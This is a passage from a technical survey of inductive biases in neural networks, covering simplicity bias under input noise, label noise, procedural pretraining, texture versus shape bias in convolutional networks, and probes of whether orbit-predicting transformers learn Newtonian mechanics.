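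Ignoring noise is useful if the underlying pattern is the one the designer wants. *Trapped by Simplicity* (Peters, Deng and colleagues, 2026) studies a case in which that pattern is often not the one wanted. The researchers drew random bit strings, labeled each with a target function, and then flipped each input bit with probability p. They trained a network on the corrupted strings with the original labels, then tested it on clean strings to see whether it had learned the target function.

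Suppose the target is the AND of three random bits, which is true only for 111, and p is 0.25. The best answer for each observed string depends on how likely the original was to be 111.

| Observed bits | Chance that the original was 111 | Best answer |
|---|---|---|
| 111 | 0.75³ ≈ 0.42 | false |
| 110, 101 or 011 | 0.75² × 0.25 ≈ 0.14 | false |
| 100, 010 or 001 | 0.75 × 0.25² ≈ 0.05 | false |
| 000 | 0.25³ ≈ 0.02 | false |

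Always answering "false" is right for 87.5 per cent of the corrupted examples, while applying AND to the corrupted bits is right for only 85.5 per cent. Minimising error therefore favours the constant answer over AND, and more data of the same kind would only reinforce the wrong function. AND becomes the best answer when (1 − p)³ exceeds one half, which requires p to be below about 0.21. A learner that outputs accurate probabilities would lose less information, because 0.42 stands out from the other values, but rounding them all to "false" removes that difference.

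Noise tends to simplify the best predictor because it weakens complicated patterns most. If a function is written as a weighted sum of parities, as in the previous section, the noise multiplies a term that involves m bits by (1 − 2p)ᵐ. With p = 0.25, a one-bit term keeps half its weight and a three-bit term keeps an eighth. Peters and colleagues prove that for a random function of n bits, when n is large, the best predictor from noisy inputs has an average sensitivity of about

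(n/π) · arccos(2p(1 − p) / (p² + (1 − p)²)).

At p = 0.25 this is about 0.30n, compared with 0.5n for the random function. The result holds only on average, and the researchers give a six-bit function for which noise makes the best predictor more sensitive. But they found no such case among functions of up to four bits or among millions of random functions of five to eight bits.

### How transformers handled the noise

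Peters and colleagues first tested functions for which the noise does not change the best answer. They used the majority of three or five relevant bits hidden among 20 to 50, and the parity of four bits among 20. An even number of flips leaves parity unchanged, and is always more likely than an odd number when the probability p of flipping each bit is below one half. With four relevant bits and p = 0.1, the parity of the corrupted bits is still right about 70 per cent of the time.

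The researchers trained 300 transformers and 300 LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, for each function and noise level. On majority, the median transformer did better than the best LSTM even at modest noise levels, and came close to the best possible accuracy. On parity, both kinds of network sometimes succeeded with clean inputs, but only transformers succeeded with noisy ones. These results are consistent with the difficulty with parity described earlier, because a parity of four bits is much less sensitive than a parity of the whole string. The simplicity bias helps here because memorising noisy examples would require a more complicated function.

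Transformers usually failed to learn more typical functions from noisy data. The researchers generated 3,200 random functions of ten bits, each depending on only five to seven of those bits. The transformers came close to the best possible accuracy on noisy data with little overfitting, but they learned the true function only when the best noisy predictor was about as sensitive as the true function and had about the same error. This result alone does not prove that simplicity bias caused the failures, because any good learner should learn the best noisy predictor when its error is clearly lower than the true function's.

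Peters and colleagues therefore designed a task in which the two errors were almost equal. The target function outputs "yes" when exactly three or four of eight relevant bits are ones, and p is 0.2. The best noisy predictor also outputs "yes" when two bits are ones. By direct calculation, this predictor is right on 62.4 per cent of noisy examples and the target function on 62.0 per cent, but the predictor's average sensitivity is 2.6, compared with 3.5 for the target function. In a training set of 10,000 examples, the predictor's expected advantage is about 39 correct answers, hardly more than chance variation.

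The transformers nevertheless moved towards the simpler function, while the LSTMs memorised the training data. When the researchers added to the loss a penalty for low sensitivity, transformers could learn the true function, but only if the penalty was about the right strength. This is good evidence that the simplicity bias had kept them from learning it. The penalty did not help with a majority of four bits at p = 0.32, where the noisy predictor had a much lower error than the true function.

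It is less clear how often this matters outside such tests. For the random functions, the true function was usually still the best predictor when p was below about 0.1, and natural datasets may be less noisy than that. Peters and colleagues suggest that errors in text could make it harder for language models to learn arithmetic, but they tested only strings of independent random bits.

### Wrong labels and the size of the dataset

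Label noise has a different effect. If a quarter of the labels in the AND example were wrong but the inputs were correct, 111 would still be labelled "true" three times out of four, and AND would remain the best predictor. The difficulty is to learn AND without memorising the wrong labels.

Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, trained transformers and plain fully connected networks to predict the parity of a hidden half of the input bits, with 0 to 40 per cent of the labels wrong. With enough training steps for the size of the dataset, the transformers coped better with wrong labels, whereas the plain networks often memorised them. But the plain networks were better at learning parities of longer strings when the labels were mostly correct. More data widened both differences.

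The amount of training also mattered, even with perfect labels. The table gives the transformers' accuracy on 18-bit strings, first with a fixed 10,000 training steps and then with 1.25 steps per training example.

| Training examples | Fixed budget: training | Fixed budget: test | Scaled budget: training | Scaled budget: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 99.3% | 53.7% | 81.7% | 49.4% |
| 8,000 | 88.9% | 75.7% | 86.7% | 70.5% |
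| 24,000 | 59.4% | 54.9% | 79.2% | 61.0% |
| 80,000 | 50.6% | 50.1% | 100% | 100% |

With the fixed budget, the transformer memorised the smallest dataset, and on the largest it did no better than guessing, even on its training examples. With the scaled budget, 80,000 examples were enough for a perfect score. The two budgets are identical at 8,000 examples, so the five-point difference in test accuracy there shows how much results vary between runs. Someone who tested only the fixed budget could easily mistake slow training for an inability to learn the function.

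More steps did not entirely remove the slowdown. On 22-bit strings, the transformers fitted 90.4 per cent of 24,000 training examples but only 77.1 per cent of 240,000, even with ten times as many steps. Paren found that it helped to spend most of a fixed budget on a tenth of the data before switching to all of it.

The comparison between architectures is less certain than the effect of the budget. At the same width setting, the transformer had about 35 times as many weights as the plain network. It also used dropout and weight decay, which the plain network lacked. Both are common safeguards against memorisation and may account for some of the transformer's resistance to wrong labels.

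### Pretraining on data without meaning

Training on random labels can speed up or slow down later learning. In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020) trained networks on photographs with random labels and then on different photographs. The second stage sometimes went faster than training from scratch, even after the researchers reset the overall size of the weights. They proved, under simplifying assumptions, that the first layer's weights line up with the main directions in which the inputs vary, which is useful whatever the labels mean. With a different initial scale and number of random classes, the second stage went more slowly than training from scratch, because later layers had specialised in the memorised labels and many of their units had stopped responding.

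*Target noise* (2026) reports that networks first trained to output noise later learned other tasks faster and with less bias towards low frequencies. The low-frequency bias behind the deep image prior therefore depends on the starting weights as well as the architecture.

Language models seem to gain more from sequences that follow rules but have no meaning. In *Procedural Pretraining*, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on the output of simple algorithms before giving them other tasks. Training on balanced brackets raised accuracy from about 10 to 98 per cent on a task that required retrieving an item from a long list. Shuffling the best training sequences for each task, which kept the symbols but destroyed their order, removed the benefit. Shuffling the trained weights within each layer also removed most of it, so the benefit did not come merely from weights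 of a better size. Larger models given a small amount of this training first could reach the usual loss on web text with 55 per cent of the text.

In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) gave models preliminary training on grids of cells that change step by step according to the states of their neighbours. Each sequence followed a different random rule, so the model had to infer the rule from the sequence itself. This preliminary training lowered perplexity, a measure of error in predicting text, by up to 6 per cent in their largest model, which had 3 billion weights. It worked better than preliminary training on ten times as much ordinary text. Models for computer code benefited most from fairly regular grids, and models for web text from more chaotic ones.

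In *Structural priors for data-efficient language learning* (2026), Veitsman, Mayer Martins and colleagues trained small models on artificial grammars, cellular automata, piano music, proteins or, as a control, random numbers before training them on English, Dutch and Chinese. Even the random numbers slightly improved the later prediction of text, which suggests that part of the gain from such pretraining requires no structure in the data. Grammars and music helped more. None of these datasets reliably improved scores on tests of language ability, and extra English text lowered the prediction error much more than any of them.

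*Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) casts more doubt on the method's practical value. The gains depended on how the researchers set the comparison model's initial weights, and they shrank as the amount of natural text grew. With only 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of distinct text, several passes over that text worked better than every synthetic alternative. Lee and colleagues, by contrast, found that the advantage persisted through 98 billion tokens of text and exceeded what they could get from better initial weights alone. It is not clear why the results differ.

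The benefit may be easier to see where real data are scarce. In *Procedural Pretraining for Molecular Property Prediction* (2026), it grew steadily as the number of labelled molecules fell, as one would expect of an inductive bias. However, the models transferred best before they had fully mastered the artificial task, which suggests that they learned the generally useful structure early and then specialised in rules that do not apply to molecules.

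## Are convolutional networks biased towards texture?

Convolutional networks trained on ordinary photographs tend to classify an image by its texture when it combines the shape of one object with the texture of another. Many researchers came to treat this as true of convolutional networks in general. Later experiments traced much of this tendency to how researchers prepare training images. Tests that remove one cue at a time also suggest that a standard network depends more on local shape than on texture. The findings disagree partly because the tests measure different things.

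### The cue-conflict experiment

A common account of image recognition held that networks combine edges into parts, and parts into whole objects. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) tested the rival idea that local texture matters more than global shape. The researchers used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, to make images such as a cat with elephant skin. Their sources were 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds and 48 textures, from 16 categories such as cat, bottle and truck. An animal's texture was usually a patch of skin or fur, while the texture for many manufactured objects was a picture filled with copies of the object, such as rows of bottles. They used only sources that all four of their networks classified correctly, and combined them into 1,280 images.

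Ten people saw each image for a fraction of a second, followed by a noise pattern that limited further visual processing. They then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 category icons. The instructions told them that there was no right or wrong answer. The networks, all trained on ImageNet, classified the same images. The usual score counts only answers that match one of the two cues:

shape bias = (shape answers) / (shape answers + texture answers).

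| | Shape | Texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

Geirhos and colleagues then repainted ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the class. A ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer network, had a shape bias of 81 per cent after training on these images. Since the architecture was the same, they concluded that the texture bias came from the ImageNet data. Texture may be enough to classify the original images. A network that could only pool evidence from patches of 9 by 9 pixels had the right class among its top five guesses for 70 per cent of ordinary test images. When it was trained and tested on repainted images, the figure was only 10 per cent.

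The original claim was therefore about networks trained on ImageNet, but others have stated it more strongly. *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation* (Sawada, Iwata and Okuda, 2026) still calls the bias "inherent to their convolutional architecture".

### Augmentation matters more than architecture

*The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hermann, Chen and Kornblith, 2019) first checked whether shape is hard for convolutional networks to learn. One test used large letters made of small copies of another letter, so that "shape" and "texture" differed only in scale. Networks trained to name the large letter did at least as well as networks trained to name the small one. Starting from small image patches evidently does not prevent a convolutional network from learning shape.

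They then varied how they trained networks on ImageNet. The standard procedure uses random crops, which can cover as little as 8 per cent of a picture. A crop that small often cuts through an object's outline but leaves plenty of its surface. Switching to central crops raised the shape bias of a ResNet-50 from 19.5 to 28.4 per cent. The effects of other changes added up, as shown in the table, where each row includes the changes in the rows above it.

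| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard random crops | 11.7% | 48.4% | 19.5% | 76.6% |
| With colour distortion, blur and noise | 20.1% | 35.5% | 36.1% | 75.9% |
| With crops of at least 64% of the picture | 29.1% | 30.7% | 48.7% | 73.5% |
| With more frequent distortion and longer training | 38.3% | 23.3% | 62.2% | 71.1% |

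Architecture had smaller effects. A network with local attention in place of every convolution had a shape bias of 20.2 per cent, against 23.2 per cent for a comparable convolutional network. Three networks designed to resemble the primate visual system had shape biases between 14.9 and 36.7 per cent.

Even networks with a strong texture bias contained information about shape. A simple classifier using the output of AlexNet's last convolutional layer could recover the shape of a conflict image 77.9 per cent of the time and the texture 65.6 per cent. Shape became harder to recover in later layers. AlexNet had learned shape features, but they had little effect on its classifications.

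The balance between shape and texture can also change within a single training run. In *On the Relationship Between Double Descent of CNNs and Shape/Texture Bias*, Iwase, Takahashi and colleagues (2025) measured shape bias using individual units and saw it fall, rise and fall again as a network trained on small photographs, some of them mislabeled.

### Objections to the conflict images

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) raises three objections to the cue-conflict experiment. Style transfer carries over colours and pieces of outline as well as texture, so a "texture" answer may depend on something else. It also paints the texture across the background, which gives a network that pools information from all positions more evidence for the texture class. The icons that people clicked on showed object outlines, which may have made them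 more likely to answer by shape.

Two control experiments by Geirhos and colleagues bear on these objections. In one, they filled silhouettes with texture and left the background white. The networks' texture bias was less pronounced, as one would expect if the painted background had contributed to it. In the other, they told people to ignore shape and report the texture, and people still showed a substantial shape bias. But that experiment used the same icons, so it can't rule out the icons' influence.

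Another problem with the human results is that people may have chosen shape partly because they couldn't tell what the texture was. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, asked 22 people to name both the shape and the texture in cue-conflict images. The participants got the shape right 78 per cent of the time and the texture only 42 per cent.

### Removing one cue at a time

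Burgert and colleagues avoided conflicts altogether. They took 800 ordinary photographs, 50 from each of 16 categories, and suppressed one cue at a time:

- For global shape, they cut the picture into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the pieces.
- For local shape, they did the same with a 6 by 6 grid, which leaves pieces about 37 pixels wide.
- For texture, they applied a bilateral filter, which smooths fine detail but keeps strong edges.
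- For colour, they converted the picture to greyscale.

Each of the twenty participants saw only one version of any photograph, either the original or one of the four altered versions. They chose a category from an alphabetical list or clicked "not clear". The networks classified the same images. The table gives accuracy on the altered photographs as a share of accuracy on the originals.

| | Without global shape | Without local shape | Without texture | Without colour |
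|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| EfficientNet | 87% | 24% | 89% | 99% |
| Vision transformer | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

Losing local shape hurt the performance of both people and networks the most, but it hurt the standard ResNet-50 far more than it hurt people. Training the same architecture with the modern recipe, which is longer and uses heavier augmentation, removed much of that difference and brought the network about level with a vision transformer, which has no convolutional layers. Modern training does not always help this much. EfficientNet, another convolutional network trained with a modern recipe, did even worse than the standard ResNet-50 when local shape was removed.

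### Preference is different from reliance

The cue-conflict experiment measures preference, or which cue wins when the two disagree. Suppression measures reliance, or how much accuracy falls when a cue is missing. A network can strongly prefer a cue it doesn't need. Suppose an ordinary photograph of a cat gives "cat" three points for fur and two for outline, and gives no other class any points. "Cat" still wins if either cue is removed. But if elephant skin replaces the fur and gives "elephant" three points, "elephant" wins by three to two. This network prefers texture in every such conflict, yet suppression would show no reliance on it.

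Kim and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 that appears to have been trained with the same modern recipe Burgert and colleagues used. On the cue-conflict images, 79 per cent of its answers that matched either cue matched the texture, against 78 per cent for the standard network. The recipe seems to have made the network much less dependent on local shape while hardly changing how often it followed texture rather than shape.

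The 80 per cent that a standard ResNet-50 keeps without texture therefore doesn't refute the original finding about conflicts. Its defenders can also point out that the two groups define texture differently. Geirhos and colleagues contrasted local texture with global shape, and their "texture" could include small shapes such as the bottles in a row, whereas Burgert and colleagues count a bottle's contour as local shape. Both sets of results fit a network that depends mainly on local structure. However, the suppression results do count against the idea that fine surface pattern is enough, because the shuffled pieces keep that pattern and the standard network still fails on most of them.

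The comparison between 80 and 28 per cent also has weaknesses:

- The alterations were not equally strong. By Burgert and colleagues' own measures, a filter with nearly the same settings left about 52 per cent of the texture in a picture, while the 6 by 6 shuffle left about 18 per cent of the shape.
- Shuffling adds artificial edges. When the researchers drew only the grid lines from an 8 by 8 shuffle over intact pictures, the standard ResNet-50's score fell to 0.54. It fell to 0.07 when they shuffled the pieces, so the lines explain part of the damage but not all of it.
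- Most of the photographs were ones that a ResNet-50 had classified with high confidence, and these may contain several strong cues. On ImageNet's full 1,000 classes, the average share of accuracy that survived was 62 per cent without texture and 24 per cent without local shape.

The two cues nevertheless ranked in the same order for 88 per cent of ImageNet classes. The exceptions make sense, as zebras, corn and stone walls were among the classes that depended unusually little on local shape.

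Kim and colleagues criticise both methods and propose a third, which shows each cue alone. Their 6,000 images show ten categories with distinctive shapes, such as hourglasses, as white contours on black, and ten with distinctive textures, such as strawberries, as rearranged patches of surface. People recognised 99 per cent of the shapes and 87 per cent of the textures. A network's score is the average of 1/r, where r is the rank of the correct class among all its possible answers. The standard ResNet-50 scored almost equally on shape (0.56) and texture (0.57). With the modern recipe, it scored 0.83 on shape and 0.67 on texture.

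This test measures what a network can recognise from one cue, not which cue it prefers or relies on. Its results also depend on the choice of categories, and the expected effects of shape-focused training disappeared when the researchers used less distinctive categories. They argue that their test is better partly because its results match what they expected from various training methods, including some that affect shape use indirectly. An independent measure of shape use would support their argument more strongly.

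Using several tests on the same networks seems safer than relying on one. *The Shape of Events* (2026), for instance, combines cue conflicts with shuffled patches in a study of nine ResNet-34 networks. Averages can also hide variation, since *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) reports that the choice between shape and texture differs significantly by kind of object.

### Everyday, medical and satellite images

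Suppression works on any image dataset, whereas style transfer needs recognisable objects. Burgert and colleagues used this to compare ResNet-50 networks on five datasets each of everyday photographs, medical images, and satellite or aerial images. Because the datasets have different numbers of classes, they rescaled the results as

(accuracy without the cue − chance) / (original accuracy − chance),

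so that 1 means no loss and 0 means guessing.

Networks depended most on local shape when classifying everyday photographs. Removing colour substantially reduced accuracy on most of the medical datasets, as one might expect for stained tissue or skin lesions, but not on the chest X-rays, which were already grey. Texture mattered for tissue and blood cells but had little effect on accuracy for retinas or skin. Satellite networks depended more on texture than networks in the other two domains, and they also lost accuracy without colour. Many satellite classes, such as fields and residential areas, are defined by repeated patterns with no characteristic outline.

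The architecture was the same throughout, so these differences must come largely from the data and the task. Earlier training also had some influence. When the satellite networks started from ImageNet weights, removing texture or colour did up to 20 per cent less damage, though the overall pattern was similar.

### Does shape bias predict generalisation?

Geirhos and colleagues suggested that a stronger shape bias makes networks more robust. Their network trained only on repainted images did better than the standard one on almost all the distortions in their tests. But on a separate benchmark of 15 corruptions, such as blur, snow and compression, its average error score was 77.3, slightly worse than the standard network's 76.7. A network trained on both repainted and ordinary images scored 69.3. The variety of the training images may therefore have mattered more than the shape bias.

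In *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024), Gavrikov and Keuper ran a broader test, comparing 48 ImageNet models that shared the ResNet-50 architecture but differed in training. Shape bias did not predict generalisation overall. On images similar to the training data, accuracy fell steadily as shape bias rose. Among networks without adversarial training (training on images altered to mislead the network), shape bias correlated moderately only with accuracy on sketches, cartoons and other renditions that lack the usual textures. Among adversarially trained networks, however, those with a balance of shape and texture did best on renditions and on deliberately misleading images.

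The link is weak partly because shape bias is a ratio, so it can rise when a network gets worse at using texture. In Kim and colleagues' results, a network with strong adversarial training had a shape bias of 74 per cent on the cue-conflict images but scored only 0.43 on the isolated shapes, below the standard network's 0.56.

The correlation between shape bias and accuracy changes direction depending on which models are compared. Hermann and colleagues found that among 16 high-performing architectures trained in the same way, those with more shape bias were more accurate on ImageNet. Gavrikov and Keuper found the opposite when they fixed the architecture and varied the training. Neither correlation is a good guide to how deliberately increasing a network's shape bias would affect its accuracy.

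Whether more shape bias helps also depends on the task. Sawada and colleagues compared a standard network with one whose filters sampled more widely spaced pixels, a change meant to encourage the use of shape. They retrained only the final layer of each network for the new task. The modified network's accuracy was 3.1 points higher on sketches but 26.5 points lower on dog breeds, which often have similar outlines and differ in their coats. Wider spacing may also have removed other kinds of fine detail, so the drop in accuracy can't be attributed to shape bias alone.

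## Does pretraining teach a model the rule behind its data?

A model that predicts a sequence well may have learned the rule that generated it, or it may have found another way to make the same predictions. Ordinary tests of prediction can't distinguish these cases, but fine-tuning the model on a few new examples sometimes can.

A world model consists of the states that generate the data and the rules that govern them. Planetary motion is a convenient test case. In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a law of force that also applies to many other problems. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a transformer that predicts orbits has a bias towards Newton's mechanics, and found that it does not. Researchers have since disagreed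 about why, and about whether the test was fair.

### The inductive bias probe

Researchers usually look for a world model with a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the numbers inside a network, fitted to predict the state. Vafa and colleagues point out that a linear probe may be able to read many descriptions of the state, but can't show which of them the model uses. Their inductive bias probe, motivated by the no-free-lunch theorem, examines how the model generalises after a little extra training. It checks whether the functions the pretrained model tends to learn are ones that the postulated world model allows.

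The researchers first specify a mapping φ that gives the state φ(x) of each input x. If the number of states is finite, the probe then works as follows:

1. Give each state a label of 0 or 1 at random, so that all inputs in the same state share a label.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the pretrained model on a small sample of inputs with these labels.
3. Record what the fine-tuned model predicts for held-out inputs.
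4. Repeat these steps many times with new labels and new samples.
5. Compare the predictions for pairs of inputs across all the repetitions.

The main experiments used 100 datasets of 100 examples each. The probe does not mark single predictions as right or wrong, because a small sample can leave several answers open. It uses two scores instead. If m_D(x) is the model's prediction for x after fine-tuning on dataset D, then

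R-IB = P[m_D(x) = m_D(x′) given that φ(x) = φ(x′)]

D-IB = 1 − P[m_D(x) = m_D(x′) given that φ(x) ≠ φ(x′)],

where the probabilities cover random datasets and random pairs of inputs. R-IB measures the bias towards respecting state, or how often inputs in the same state get the same prediction. D-IB measures the bias towards distinguishing state, or how often inputs in different states get different predictions.

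### Two states and four inputs

Suppose a piece starts at position 1 on a line with two positions. The sequences "stay" and "right, left" both end at position 1, while "right" and "right, stay" both end at position 2. The learner gets the labels of "stay" and "right", which end at different positions, and predicts the labels of all four sequences.

An ideal learner always makes the same prediction for sequences that end at the same position, such as "right, left" and "stay", or "right, stay" and "right", so its R-IB is 1. The labels of the two positions are equally likely to be 00, 01, 10 or 11, so sequences that end at different positions get the same prediction half the time, and the ideal D-IB is 0.5.

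| How the learner predicts | R-IB | D-IB |
|---|---|---|
| By position (ideal) | 1 | 0.5 |
| Always 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A coin flip for each sequence | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| By whether the last move was "stay" | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The constant learner matches the ideal on R-IB and the coin flipper matches it on D-IB, so neither score is enough alone. The last learner gives "right, stay" the same label as "stay", even though the two end at different positions, and falls short of the ideal on both scores. Vafa and colleagues rescale their published scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is what an uninformative model would get.

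### A transformer that predicts orbits but not forces

For the orbit experiment, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems, each with a star and one to ten planets. The model received positions at regular intervals and had to predict the next ones. The researchers divided each coordinate into about 7,000 bins, roughly 2 million kilometres wide, and treated every bin as a separate token.

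The model predicted new orbits with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means perfect prediction. Even 100 steps ahead, its squared error was about a thousand times smaller than that of a baseline that assumed the planets had not moved.

The states in this case are continuous (masses, relative positions and relative velocities), so the researchers used a more general version of the probe. They fine-tuned the transformer on random linear functions of the state and measured the similarity of its predictions for two inputs as

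−E_D[(m_D(x) − m_D(x′))²].

They then compared this with the same quantity for an oracle, a simple learner that receives the true state, and the two did not match. The transformer often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and different predictions for orbits in similar states.

A second test used gravity directly. Newton's law gives the force between a planet and its star as

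F = G m₁m₂/r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the transformer to predict the size of this force in thousands of solar systems. They then applied symbolic regression, a computer search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to its predictions on five random samples.

| Sample | Formula for the predicted force (up to a constant factor) |
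|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

None of these resembles Newton's law. Three of them leave out the distance, so they would give a planet the same force throughout its orbit. When the researchers gave the true state to an oracle that averages the two most similar training examples, the same search recovered Newton's law from all five samples.

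Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer extrapolates as if it had a different law for each sample. But all five formulas describe the output of one fine-tuned network, so the variation may only mean that no short formula fits its predictions. Either way, the predictions were poor. A version trained on pairs of bodies with similar masses did no better, and the formula fitted to its predictions was m₁/exp(r).

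A small test of language models also gave mostly poor results. The researchers gave OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro the positions in five orbits and about 2 per cent of the force values, without saying that the values were forces. Much stronger models have since come out.

### Legal moves and full boards

Vafa and colleagues also tested two settings with a finite number of states. One was a lattice, where a piece moves left, moves right or stays in place on a line of up to five positions. The other was the board game Othello, where two players take turns placing discs on an 8 by 8 board. The models learned to predict the next move from lists of moves alone. Their top prediction was always legal on the lattice and was legal at least 99 per cent of the time in Othello.

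The table gives the probe scores for two of the five architectures. The "untrained" models had the same fine-tuning but started from random weights.

| Model | Lattice R-IB | Lattice D-IB | Othello R-IB | Othello D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, untrained | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Transformer, pretrained | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| LSTM, untrained | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
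| LSTM, pretrained | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

On the lattice, pretraining gave the LSTM a fairly strong bias towards the true position. In Othello, pretraining made the transformer no better at treating equivalent move sequences alike and more likely to confuse different boards.

The models are more likely to confuse states that allow the same next moves. Many different Othello boards share the same legal moves, as do positions 2, 3 and 4 on the five-position lattice, and a model can predict legal moves perfectly without separating such states. Vafa and colleagues therefore calculated D-IB separately for pairs of states with the same legal moves and pairs with different ones. In Othello, the transformer scored 0.46 on pairs with the same legal moves and 0.63 on the others. Every architecture scored lower on pairs with the same legal moves in both settings. When they fine-tuned models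 to output the whole board, the predicted boards often contained errors but still implied the correct set of legal moves.

This may also help explain why the transformer did worst on the lattice. A recurrent network has to carry its position from one move to the next, while a transformer can look back at the whole list of moves and compute only what it needs for the next prediction.

The same paper contains evidence that pretraining did teach the models a good deal about the board. When fine-tuned to predict which colour had more discs, the pretrained transformer was right 95.6 per cent of the time, compared with 75.4 per cent for one without pretraining. Pretraining helped every architecture on this task and on two others that depend on the board.

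Vafa and colleagues say that models with better probe scores did better on these tasks. They combine the two scores into the ratio R-IB/(1 − D-IB) and report its correlations with accuracy as 0.48, 0.65 and 0.96, without their signs. Recalculating the correlations from the published scores of all ten models gives values of the same size, but all three are negative. Models with better ratios tended to be less accurate, so the claim that the probe predicts transfer lacks support.

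The scores also depend on how much fine-tuning data the model receives. In Othello, the pretrained transformer scored 0.86 on R-IB and 0.36 on D-IB with 10 examples, and 0.58 and 0.85 with 500. Comparisons between models tested in the same way are therefore more reliable than any single score. The Othello inputs were limited to the first ten moves of a game.

### Coordinates as unrelated tokens

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure on orbits to how Vafa and colleagues set up the problem. A transformer represents each token by a list of numbers, called an embedding, which is random at the start of training. Bins 3,500 and 3,501 are neighbours in space, but their embeddings are initially no more alike than those of any other two bins, so the model has to learn from the data which bins are close together.

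Liu and colleagues used a linear probe to recover coordinates from the original orbit model's embeddings, but the R² was only about 0.86. Points on a circular orbit turned into four fuzzy clouds. Liu and colleagues argue that a model without an accurate map can't calculate distances, and so can't calculate a force that depends on distance.

In a simpler experiment with waves in one dimension, they measured how the quality of the map depends on the number of training tokens, D, and the number of bins, V. The results fit the formula

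1 − R² ≈ 0.52 · D^(−1.15) · V^(1.33).

Doubling the number of bins makes the error about 2.5 times larger, and the model then needs about 2.2 times as much data to compensate. These estimates come from a formula based on runs with 64 to 1,024 bins. With 7,000 bins, extra data helped less and less, while cutting the number of bins to 128 helped a lot. But bins that are too wide make the predictions coarse.

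The other remedy is to feed in the coordinates as ordinary numbers, which already contain the map. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found it worked worse. Liu and colleagues attribute that to accumulating errors. When a model generates an orbit, each prediction becomes part of the input for the next, and small errors can grow until the planet crashes into the sun or flies off. Bins limit this by forcing each prediction onto a fixed set of values.

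To make the model more stable, Liu and colleagues added random noise to the past positions during training but kept the true next position as the target, so the model had to learn to recover from errors in its input. The best noise level had a standard deviation of 0.1, for orbits with an average radius of roughly 0.5 to 2. With this change, continuous coordinates gave better predictions than bins at every dataset size they tried.

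The weak map in the embeddings is good evidence that the tokens made learning harder. The original model may still have had an accurate map somewhere, since it predicted positions almost perfectly. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it might store the map in a form that a linear probe misses.

### Kepler with a long context, Newton with a short one

Fixing the coordinates did not produce Newton's law. That also required a change to the context length, which is the number of past positions the model can use. In Newton's mechanics, a planet's position and velocity determine its future motion when the sun's pull is known, and two recent positions are enough to estimate both. For a short time step Δt,

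r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²,

where r is the position and a is the acceleration that the force produces. The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and the last one bends it towards the sun.

A planet in a circular orbit of radius 1, in units where its acceleration is also 1, moves from (0.980, −0.199) to (1, 0) in one time step of 0.2, the step used in these experiments. If it continued in a straight line at the same speed, it would next reach (1.020, 0.199). The acceleration shifts this point by 0.2² = 0.04 towards the sun, to (0.980, 0.199), which is the correct position to three decimal places. To predict this position from only the previous two, a model has to compute something equivalent to the force.

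A model given 100 positions can instead fit an ellipse to the past orbit and continue along the curve, as Kepler might have done. Liu and colleagues used linear probes to look for both kinds of quantity inside their models.

| Context length | R² for the force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 positions | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

Intermediate context lengths gave intermediate results. Models with longer contexts also predicted orbits more accurately, probably because noise has less effect on an ellipse fitted to many points. The training objective therefore does not favour Newton's approach over Kepler's, and someone choosing a model by its predictions would choose the Keplerian one.

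### How much the experimenters supplied

These results show that input format and context length can change what a transformer learns from orbits, so a failed probe is weak evidence about transformers in general. But the success with a context of two positions depended heavily on the experimenters, who chose that length because they already knew the form of Newton's equations. That choice left the model little to work out except the force.

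Their task was also easier than the original one because it had one planet, one time step and a sun whose pull always had the same strength. Vafa and colleagues used data in which the star's mass varied from 0.5 to 5 times that of the Sun. Two positions are not enough to infer how strongly such a star pulls, so the model would need at least a third. Applying the remedy to the original problem would also require supplying the mass.

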